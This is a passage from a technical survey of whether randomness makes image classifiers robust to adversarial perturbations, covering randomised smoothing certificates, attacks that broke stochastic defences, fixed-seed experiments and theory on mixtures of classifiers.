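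The lead over other stochastic networks is less certain. The results for Adv-BNN, PNI and Learn2Perturb come from the Learn2Perturb paper, not from new attacks on those networks. The copied PGD figures for PNI and Learn2Perturb are from an attack that did not average over noise draws. That mismatch favours the rivals, but the comparison still mixes different code and training set-ups.

The paper's own tests with other attacks reveal a bigger problem. The score-only Square attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 49.0% at radius 8/255, so robust accuracy at that radius is at most 49.0%. PGD with 100 random restarts left accuracy at 71.2%. An attack with access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without it, so the gradients PGD used were probably misleading. The paper includes this sign in its checklist for gradient masking, but rules it out by comparing PGD with attacks that change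 only a few pixels. Accuracy under PGD also falls strangely little as the radius grows. A radius of 1/255 lowers it from 93.2% to 73.2%, and a radius 16 times as large lowers it by only another 3.5 points.

These figures do not test the theorem, because the paper does not calculate $\Delta$ for the deep networks. It checks the bound on a linear classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones, where $\Delta$ is exactly the attack's radius times the sum of the absolute weights. The bound held at every attack strength and remained informative for perturbations too small to notice. Correlated noise again gave better accuracy than independent noise, and it also gave a better bound.

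### The certificate for a majority vote

A bound on the change in the label distribution also protects the majority vote. Pinot and colleagues show that if the most likely label leads the next one by at least $2\epsilon$, no allowed perturbation can make another label more likely, because each label's probability changes by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the top two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The lead is 0.8, so $\epsilon$ can be as large as 0.4, which corresponds to a perturbation radius of 0.52.

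Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise on the input has a stronger guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the vote stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

In the same example the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

To see where the formula comes from, take two classes and suppose the network gives the right label with probability $p$ when noise is added to $x$. Many different networks fit that description. The one that suffers most from a perturbation $\delta$ is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to $\delta$, and at $x+\delta$ it is still right with probability

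$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The attacker cannot change the vote as long as this probability exceeds one half, which means $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone, because such a worst-case network exists.

The formula also improves the guarantee for a single draw. At $\|\delta\| = \sigma$, an image with $p = 0.95$ has at least a 74% chance of being classified correctly, compared with only 57% if we subtract 0.383. For the network with 82.4% clean accuracy and $\sigma = 0.5$, the guarantee at radius 0.5 rises from 44% to 47%. The 47% is calculated as if every image had the same $p$, but the formula is convex in $p$, so differences between images can only raise the average. Pinot and colleagues mention in a remark that bounds of this type are possible.

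The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any network, including a random one. One can therefore add input noise to a classifier with noisy weights and certify the vote over both kinds of noise. The certificate comes from the input noise alone, and the weight noise affects it only by changing $p$.

$p$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this took 110 seconds per image in 2019, while an ordinary prediction from 100 draws took 0.15 seconds. The number of draws also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 10,000 draws in a sample agree, the lower limit is 0.9993 and the certified radius is $3.2\sigma$, even if the network would return the same label everywhere.

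Researchers still use this certificate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies it to CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 draws. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, but its method relies on a local linear approximation of the network, which the original theorem doesn't need.

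Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The table shows results from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. The first two rows are baselines that remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. In the third, a separate smoothed network chooses the noise scale for each image, and the certified radius is the smaller of the radii for that choice and for the label.

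| Noise scale | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row contains a zero because the certified radius is capped at $3.2 \times 0.5 = 1.6$. Choosing the noise for each image slightly weakens the guarantee at small radii but provides some guarantee at 2.0. The proof requires the chosen noise scale to be constant within the certified radius, and the paper formalises it in the proof assistant Lean.

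These are $\ell_2$ guarantees, and they are weak when converted to the usual $\ell_\infty$ benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 in every coordinate has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. At radius 1.75, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies 8.8% of images. Standard adversarial training classifies about 44% of images correctly under the strongest attacks at that $\ell_\infty$ radius, but that accuracy is not proven.

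### A small gap is not the same as high accuracy

The main objection to bounding the gap is that a classifier can have a small gap because it is inaccurate even without an attack. A classifier that ignores the image and picks one of ten labels at random has a gap of zero and is right 10% of the time. Large amounts of noise push any classifier towards a small gap and low accuracy.

The alignment bound gives an example with less extreme noise, again with $\Delta = 1$ and $w^\top\Sigma w = 4$. Suppose the noise-free score favours the right label by 3 on some images and by 0.5 on the others. Without noise, the attacker can cause the classifier to mislabel every image in the second group and none in the first. With noise, the attack lowers the probability of a correct label from 0.933 to 0.841 for an image in the first group, and from 0.599 to 0.401 for an image in the second.

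| Share of images with a margin of 3 | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | off | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 80% | on | 87% | 75% | 11 points |
| 50% | off | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 50% | on | 77% | 62% | 15 points |

The noise shrinks the gap in both cases, but it lowers accuracy under attack when most images are far from the boundary. It raises that accuracy only when enough images are so close to the boundary that the attacker could get them misclassified if there were no noise.

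Pinot and colleagues accept that nearly uniform noise makes a classifier robust but useless, and write that they have controlled the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, not evaded it. They reply that the bound works together with clean accuracy, which anyone can measure. Their network has a larger gap than random guessing, whose gap is zero, but its guarantee is about 45% instead of 10%. The objection is even weaker against randomised smoothing, because certified accuracy counts an image only if the vote is right. Neither guarantee shows that a deterministic network with the same clean accuracy would do worse.

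The aligned-noise network lost only 0.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the objection seems not to apply to it, but the small loss also makes its robustness harder to attribute to the theorem. If the noise almost never changes a clean prediction, most images must have a margin of several standard deviations of the noise. The bound is below 1 only when $\Delta$ is less than $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$ standard deviations. On an image with a larger margin than that, any attack weak enough to keep the bound below 1 is also too weak to fool the network with its noise switched off.

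## The view that the robustness does not come from the randomness

Sceptics think that noise mostly makes robustness harder to measure. When a randomised classifier does well in a test, they suspect either that the attack was too weak or that the robustness comes from something a deterministic classifier could also have.

### Randomised defences that fell to better attacks

Evidence that defences were being tested with weak attacks goes back to 2018, when Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences just accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks completely broke six of those, including three that drew fresh randomness at every prediction.

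Stochastic activation pruning switches off random activations in each layer. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and added a random border of zeros. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a few fixed combinations of size and position, and thought attacking many more would be "computationally impossible". There are only about 12,500 combinations, and an EOT attack that sampled from them cut accuracy to 0%. The remaining defence randomly dropped pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the photograph from patches of clean images. Its accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%.

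Athalye and colleagues also tested pruning and resizing more strictly, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Accuracy was still below 10% for pruning and 0% for resizing, so the attacks did not depend on a lucky random draw, and hiding the draw gave almost no protection.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that some of these defences were weaker still. They took five that others had broken with EOT and attacked them using ordinary PGD, with one random draw per step and no averaging, after adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. Against random resizing, PGD needed 200 gradients, where the EOT attack had used 30,000. Many small steps average out the randomness without EOT, as long as the gradients don't vary too much between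 draws. EOT did help when the noise was heavier. On a network with Gaussian input noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence that does not depend on it in a principled way. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) reported slightly more favourable results in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. They tested three defences that randomly alter the image, and all three helped against attackers who knew little about the defence. A fully informed attacker defeated all three, though more randomness forced that attacker to use more steps or larger perturbations. Extra steps only take more computing time, but a defence that forces the attacker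 beyond the perturbation limit makes the classifier more robust.

### How training under the noise can undo the defence

A network trained without the noise makes many mistakes when it is added, so designers usually train on noisy images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training works against the defence, because it teaches the network to give the same answer whatever noise is drawn. A network that did so perfectly would behave as if there were no noise, including under attack.

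They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Retraining moves the decision boundary by 1 to compensate. The table shows the results for $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

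| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of right answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. On that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks with retraining and disappears with voting. They prove that, in this setting, noise always provides less robustness as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the random draw.

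However, accuracy under attack is lowest where their measure is highest, and no version with noise beats the classifier without it. The noise therefore gave no real protection here for retraining to destroy. It could hardly have given any, since with a single coordinate the same perturbation is the worst one for every draw, and the attacker loses nothing by not seeing the draw.

Experiments on photographs gave a similar pattern. One defence, BaRT, applies several random transformations to each image. Retraining on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma \ge 0.3$, an attacker aiming for a particular wrong label nearly always failed before retraining and did much better afterwards. Some of the early failure must come from the noise itself, because it is hard to push a network towards a chosen label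 when it is already making errors at random. Gao and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness to these errors. They exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism when it is used to certify predictions, and Cohen and colleagues found that training with the same noise helps in that case.

### Fixing the random seed

A more direct test is to remove the unpredictability and measure how much robustness remains. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) did this for three defences on CIFAR-10 in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They reset the random seed before every prediction, so that the classifier always used the same noise, and ran PGD on both the fixed and the random versions.

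For randomised smoothing, the random-noise and fixed-noise versions converged at about five noisy copies per prediction, far fewer than the 100 that Cohen and colleagues used. Lucas and colleagues credit the robustness to voting over several points near the image. This is roughly what one would expect, because a vote over many draws is almost deterministic. Fixing the noise loses the robustness certificate, since an attacker who knows the noise patterns can tailor a perturbation to them, but knowing the patterns did not make PGD more effective once there were five copies.

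The clearest result in the paper comes from the second defence, which adds noise to the image and then shifts it slightly towards images that are more likely under an energy-based model. The fixed and random versions of this defence were almost equally robust even with a single noisy copy, so voting cannot explain the result.

The results for DiffPure were less clear-cut. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is a model trained to turn noise into images. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Three seeds matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, although by their figures randomness still accounts for 21 percentage points.

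Later work suggests that randomness contributes much more to the robustness. A diffusion model can add new noise at every denoising step, but Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the noise added at the start. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared attackers who knew different parts of the noise. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, a defence with random denoising steps kept much of its robustness, while one with deterministic steps lost nearly all of it. The random version's robustness fell sharply only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising.

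Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed all the noise and got the following robust accuracies.

| Dataset | Attack | Noise random | Noise random, attack averages gradients | Noise fixed and known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | PGD | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ radius 4/255 | BPDA, which approximates the gradient | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

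Liu, Liu and colleagues call randomness the main source of the robustness, whereas Liu and Wei treat all the robustness that disappears with fixed noise as gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, averaging the gradients removes 12.6 points, which were certainly due to a weak attack. The other 35.6 points disappear only when the attacker knows the noise, which changes the measure from $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ to $R_{\mathrm{seen}}$, in the terms of the first section. A defender who keeps the draw secret never faces such an attacker, so calling the whole difference masking goes too far.

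How much protection a secret seed gives depends on whether one perturbation can fool most draws. Liu and Wei found that perturbations made for two different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means identical directions. The EOT perturbation had a similarity of 0.17 to the one made for the seed in use. If different draws need different perturbations, keeping the seed secret gives a lot of protection. But a low similarity does not rule out a shared perturbation that the attack failed to find.

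The 23.7% that remains does fit the sceptics' view. With the noise fixed, and so with no random draw, the diffusion model compressed the region around an image, shrinking a cloud of perturbed images from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24. Stronger compression was associated with higher robust accuracy across different kinds of diffusion model.

### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness can make a classifier less safe, because an attacker who needs only one wrong answer can keep submitting the same image. If each draw is right with probability 0.95, the chance that all $N$ answers are right is $0.95^N$, which falls to 0.60 after ten attempts and 0.36 after twenty. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

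An attacker can make a randomised classifier err without an adversarial perturbation, by submitting the same image repeatedly. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the predictions into votes. Randomised smoothing's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, while the fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed level.

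Voting protects most images but not those near a decision boundary. With two classes, if a single copy is right 70% of the time, a vote over 100 copies is almost never wrong. At 60%, the vote is right about 97% of the time, so ten votes in a row are all right only about 76% of the time.

How much this matters depends on the application. Lucas and colleagues are thinking of settings where querying the model is easy and carries little risk, and where the attacker gains a lot by fooling it. That may be true for someone trying to get malware past a scanner, but not for someone at a passport gate. Sharad and colleagues rule out repetition by defining an attack as allowing only one adversarial image per original. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the expected scores over all the noise, which are deterministic. An attacker would then have to average enough draws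 to show that the image fools the classifier defined by those expected scores, and a single misclassified draw would not count.

The comparison with a fixed seed also makes randomness look slightly worse than it is, because it requires the attacker to submit the same image each time. An attacker facing a deterministic classifier can make a slightly different change at each attempt, and some of these may fool the classifier.

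### Replacing the noise with a fixed vote

A defender can draw several noise values in advance, instead of fixing one seed, and return the majority vote over those same values for every input. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* that such a vote can retain much of a randomised classifier's robustness.

Take an image on which even the worst allowed perturbation makes a draw wrong with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. For any one perturbation, the chance that a vote over $t$ stored draws is wrong shrinks exponentially with $t$. Adding up this chance over all the allowed perturbations, of which there are $|A|$, shows that

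$$t = \frac{100}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{|A|}{\tau}$$

draws are enough to keep the total below $\tau$. The adversarial risk of the fixed vote is then at most $\tau$ plus the share of images that lack the margin $\gamma$, with probability at least $1-\tau$ over the stored draws. The attacker may know every stored value, because the vote is right for all the perturbations at once.

For images, the guarantee requires a very large number of stored draws. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 values, so $\ln|A|$ is about 8,700. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the formula gives 87 million draws. Its constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but a standard concentration inequality still gives about 435,000. The risk can also rise, because if the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of 10%, up to 25% of images may lack the margin.

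In experiments, far fewer draws were enough. Ahmadi and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 whose first layer consists mostly of untrained random filters. The original method draws new filters for each prediction, but they trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a majority vote.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 11 networks with fixed filters | 86.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
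| Vote over 30 fresh draws of the filters | 85.8% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

The fixed vote did slightly better on every measure, so fresh randomness seems to have added nothing. But each of the 11 networks had trained with its own filters, unlike in the theorem's construction, so part of the result may be the benefit of an ordinary ensemble. The attacks also look weak. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should not leave accuracy higher than plain PGD does.

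### Noise during training only

If noise works by improving the weights, a defender can use it in training and then drop it. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) produced noise in hardware by lowering a graphics processor's voltage until its arithmetic made occasional small errors. They trained three fairly small image classifiers on this processor, and the errors affected the gradients and weight updates as well as the network's signals. At prediction time the processor ran at its normal voltage, so the classifiers were deterministic and there was no random draw hidden from an attacker.

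Networks trained at low voltage were more robust under 100-step PGD than networks trained at normal voltage with the same seeds and settings, both with and without adversarial training. Omidi and colleagues suggest that the hardware errors act as a regulariser and may favour flatter minima. The gain was much smaller for the largest network, MobileNetV3, and they call the results preliminary. They did not compare the hardware errors with software noise of the same size or use a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking remains possible.

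Noise on the weights behaved differently in the one comparable test. When Rakin and colleagues switched off the noise in a PNI network, its robust accuracy fell by more than 14 points. The sceptics' tests provide little evidence about such models. All three defences in Lucas and colleagues' fixed-seed experiments add noise to the image, and Gao and colleagues' argument about retraining covers only defences that alter the image. The random filters are the closest thing to noisy weights in these tests, but training does not adjust the filters' scale.

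## Can a deterministic classifier always do as well?

In the fixed-seed tests, some classifiers lost almost no robustness when their noise stopped changing, but those tests compared only particular models. With two classes, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low, provided the defender may use any deterministic classifier. This can fail if there are three or more classes, or if the deterministic classifier has to come from a fixed family, such as networks of one size.

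Most work on this question studies mixtures. A mixture has a set of member classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction. A network with Gaussian noise on its weights is a mixture with infinitely many members, one for each possible noise draw.

### A proof in favour of mixtures

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treated attack and defence as a game and proved that a mixture of two classifiers can leave the attacker with a lower payoff than any deterministic classifier can. The payoff is the error rate minus a penalty for moving inputs. The penalty is $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input moved; in another version it depends on the distance. The proof assumes two classes, classifiers that predict from the sign of a continuous score, and an attacker who does not randomise.

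The mixture combines the given classifier $h_1$ with $h_2$, the classifier that does best against the strongest attack on $h_1$. That attack pushes points across the boundary of $h_1$, so $h_2$ reverses the answers of $h_1$ in a band on either side of it. Suppose the attacker's penalty for moving a point is $\lambda = 0.3$ and the mixture uses $h_1$ 80% of the time. Against $h_1$ alone, the attacker gains $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ by pushing a point across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same push fools only $h_1$, so the gain falls to $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. The attacker can also fool $h_2$ alone at some new points, but this works only 20% of the time, so the expected gain of 0.2 is less than the penalty of 0.3.

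The result depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$, because the proof requires the probability of $h_1$ to be above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, that probability has to approach 1, and the mixture turns into $h_1$. The theorem therefore does not cover the attacker in the definition of $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, who can move inputs without penalty.

Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved, under mild conditions on the loss, that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee with a mixture equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee without knowing the classifier. Approximate mixed Nash equilibria therefore always exist, meaning pairs of random strategies from which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. In their coin-toss example, when the attacker sends each point at 0 left or right with equal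 probability, neither of the two classifiers, nor any mixture of them, has a risk below 3/4.

But an equilibrium depends on which classifiers the defender may use, and in this example always answering +1 still beats the coin toss. The theorem shows that randomising is enough to reach the best guaranteed value, not that it is necessary. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks beat a single adversarially trained one by only a little over one percentage point of robust accuracy. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and Meunier and colleagues thought the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

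### A claimed 55% and a stronger attack

Pinot and colleagues (2020) reported a much larger gain. They trained one network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. Because there were only two networks, the attack could follow the exact gradient of the expected loss, so the gain cannot be explained by an attack that used too few noise draws.

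The exact expected loss is the wrong objective for attacking a randomised ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on this loss can miss adversarial perturbations even when the members are linear. The gradient is then a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors, so PGD attacks a combination of the members rather than any classifier in the ensemble.

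For example, take two linear classifiers, each used half of the time, with weight vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose each is wrong when the product of its weight vector and the perturbation exceeds 0.9, and the perturbation can have length at most 1. Pushing along either weight vector gives a product of 1 and fools that classifier, so the attacker can cause an error half of the time. The averaged gradient points along $(1, 0)$, where both products are 0.6 and neither classifier is wrong. With the logistic loss, running PGD for longer would not help, because the perturbation that fools neither classifier has a higher expected loss (0.554) than one that fools either of them (0.506).

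Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and changes the current perturbation enough to cross it, then keeps the change if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for mixtures of linear two-class classifiers that all classify the unaltered input correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if there is one, although not necessarily the one that lowers accuracy most. They rebuilt the mixtures of Pinot and colleagues on several datasets. The table gives robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

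| Dataset and network | Adversarially trained network alone, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the expected loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under ARC, every mixture was less robust than the single network it was built from. Ten random restarts did not make PGD stronger, and the CIFAR-10 mixture of ResNet-20s still had 63% accuracy under that attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each network and attacked each version with ARC, the best choice was always to use the adversarially trained network with probability 1.

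Simple arithmetic also rules out the original 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the added network has no robust accuracy of its own. On the 42% of images where the adversarially trained network withstands attack, the attacker can still fool the added network, so the mixture is at most 80% accurate. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the adversarially trained network, so the mixture is at most 20% accurate. The total is $0.42 \times 0.8 + 0.58 \times 0.2 = 0.452$, so the mixture's true robust accuracy was at most about 45%.

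### When a mixture beats its own members

This failure was partly due to the choice of members. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when a mixture has a lower adversarial risk than the best of its members. For each input, take the share of members that the attacker could fool if they were free to use a different perturbation for each. Then subtract the largest share that a single perturbation can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins only by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. The mixture's risk is

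$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\text{mixture}) = \text{average risk of the members} - \text{expected gap}.$$

The average risk of the members is $R_{\mathrm{seen}}$ from the first section, so the expected gap is the value of keeping the draw secret. A mixture beats its best member exactly when

$$\text{expected gap} > \text{average risk of the members} - \text{risk of the best member}.$$

In other words, secrecy has to be worth more than the cost of sometimes using a worse classifier.

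The gap can be anything from zero to one. If the members' boundaries are nested, there is no gap, because any perturbation that fools the hardest member to fool also fools the rest. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take one input and infinitely many linear classifiers, one for each direction, whose boundaries just touch the region the attacker can reach. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, but a different perturbation is needed to fool each one, so a random choice among them has a risk of 0.

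A less extreme example has four points in the plane and an attacker who can move each by a distance of 1. Half of the data sits at $(0, 1)$ with label +1. The rest has label −1 and is split equally between a left point $(-2.7, 1.1)$, a right point $(2.7, 1.1)$ and a bottom point $(0, -2)$. The lowest adversarial risk of any linear classifier is 1/3, which two mirror-image lines achieve. One is safe at the left point but can be fooled at the right, and the other is the reverse. Both can be fooled at the bottom point, but not by the same perturbation. If a coin toss chooses between them, the attacker therefore succeeds half of the time at each of the three −1 points, for a risk of 1/4. The formula gives the same answer. The average risk is 1/3, and the gap is 1/2 at the bottom point, which holds 1/6 of the data, so the mixture's risk is $1/3 - 1/12 = 1/4$.

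Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already solved the case of two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks and $P$ the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with one perturbation. If

$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|,$$

the best mixture uses each member half of the time and has a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)$. If not, the defender does at least as well by always using the better member. No other pair of probabilities can be the only best choice, so the unequal probabilities that had looked best for the earlier mixtures were themselves a sign of a faulty attack. The risk also can't fall below half of the larger of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ unless one member is already that good by itself. Pairing a robust network with one that always fails under attack, as Pinot and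 colleagues did, makes $|\eta_1 - \eta_2|$ large and the condition hard to meet.

The condition is hard to meet even with equally good networks, because perturbations made for one network often fool another. Testing how well perturbations transfer can also be misleading. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag mixed three networks that another group had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for the others and 0% accurate on those made for itself. If those were the only perturbations available, the mixture would be right about 58% of the time. The ARC attack cut its accuracy to 14.9%, because some perturbations fool several of the networks at once, though an attack on a single network seldom finds them.

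The 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag also introduces BARRE, a training method that uses boosting to build mixtures according to these conditions. The claim for it is more modest than the one from 2020. BARRE's mixtures are about as robust as adversarially trained networks and as a strong deterministic ensemble, but need much less computation, because each prediction runs only one small network. The deterministic ensemble runs every member and needs about four times the computation of a single network. Needing less computation is also the main advantage left to randomised classifiers in the two-class theory.

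### With two classes, some threshold does at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a mixture, even when the mixture beats all of its own members. The same proof covers noise of any kind.

Label the classes 0 and 1, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers 1 on input $x$. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $h_t$ that answers 1 when $p(x) > t$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier $h_{1/2}$ is the majority vote.

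For an input with label 0, let $M$ be the highest value of $p$ that the attacker can reach. The attacker can make the randomised classifier err with probability $M$. The attacker can make $h_t$ err if some point within reach has $p > t$, which holds for every $t$ below $M$. These thresholds make up a fraction $M$ of the interval from 0 to 1.

For an input with label 1, let $m$ be the lowest value of $p$ the attacker can reach. The attacker can then make the randomised classifier wrong with probability $1 - m$. They can also fool the classifier $h_t$ if some point within reach has $p \le t$. This holds for every $t \ge m$, which is a share $1 - m$ of the thresholds.

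On every input, then, the error under attack is the same for the randomised classifier as for the thresholded classifiers on average. Averaging over the data gives

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h) = \int_0^1 R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h_t)\, dt.$$

An average cannot be lower than all of the values being averaged, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier with adversarial risk no higher than the randomised classifier's.

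In the four-point example, the coin toss answers +1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, so thresholding it gives only two classifiers. A threshold below 1/2 gives the rule "answer +1 if either line does". An attack can make this rule wrong at all three −1 points, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives the rule "answer +1 only if both lines do". This rule is safe at the left and right points, because one line is safe at each, and at the bottom point, because no single perturbation fools both lines there. Its adversarial risk is 0. The coin toss has a risk of 1/4, the average of the two.

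The mixture has lower risk than any single line, and a wedge made from the same two lines has lower risk still. In this example, the wrong threshold gives twice the mixture's risk. The theorem does not identify the right threshold in advance, and it need not be the 1/2 used in a majority vote.

The proof also explains why the result does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. Suppose an attacker incurs a penalty of 0.3 for each input they attack, and can raise the probability of an error on some input from 0 to 0.2. Against the randomised classifier, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the attacker leaves the input alone and gains 0. A fifth of the thresholded classifiers can always be fooled on this input, and attacking one of those gives a net gain of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The attacker's average gain over all the thresholded classifiers is therefore 0.14. The two sides of the formula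 no longer match because the penalty can deter an attacker when an error is unlikely but not when it is certain.

### The matching classifier may lie outside the family

The deterministic classifier that the theorem guarantees may not be of the same type as the mixture's members. For a mixture of $M$ equally likely members, there are $M$ thresholded classifiers, where the $k$-th outputs 1 when at least $k$ members output 1. One of these is at least as robust as the mixture. If the members have unequal probabilities, their votes are weighted by those probabilities.

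For Gaussian noise on the input, the matching classifier is a version of randomised smoothing that may require a share of the vote other than one half. For noise on the parameters, it answers 1 when more than a share $t$ of noise draws give that answer. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not describe this set of classifiers further, but the linear classifier from the first section gives an example. With mean weights $\mu = (2, 0)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the probability of answering +1 is $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and $\mu$. The majority vote answers +1 on the usual half-plane. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier answers +1 only within about 50 degrees of $\mu$, and no linear classifier can produce this wedge-shaped region.

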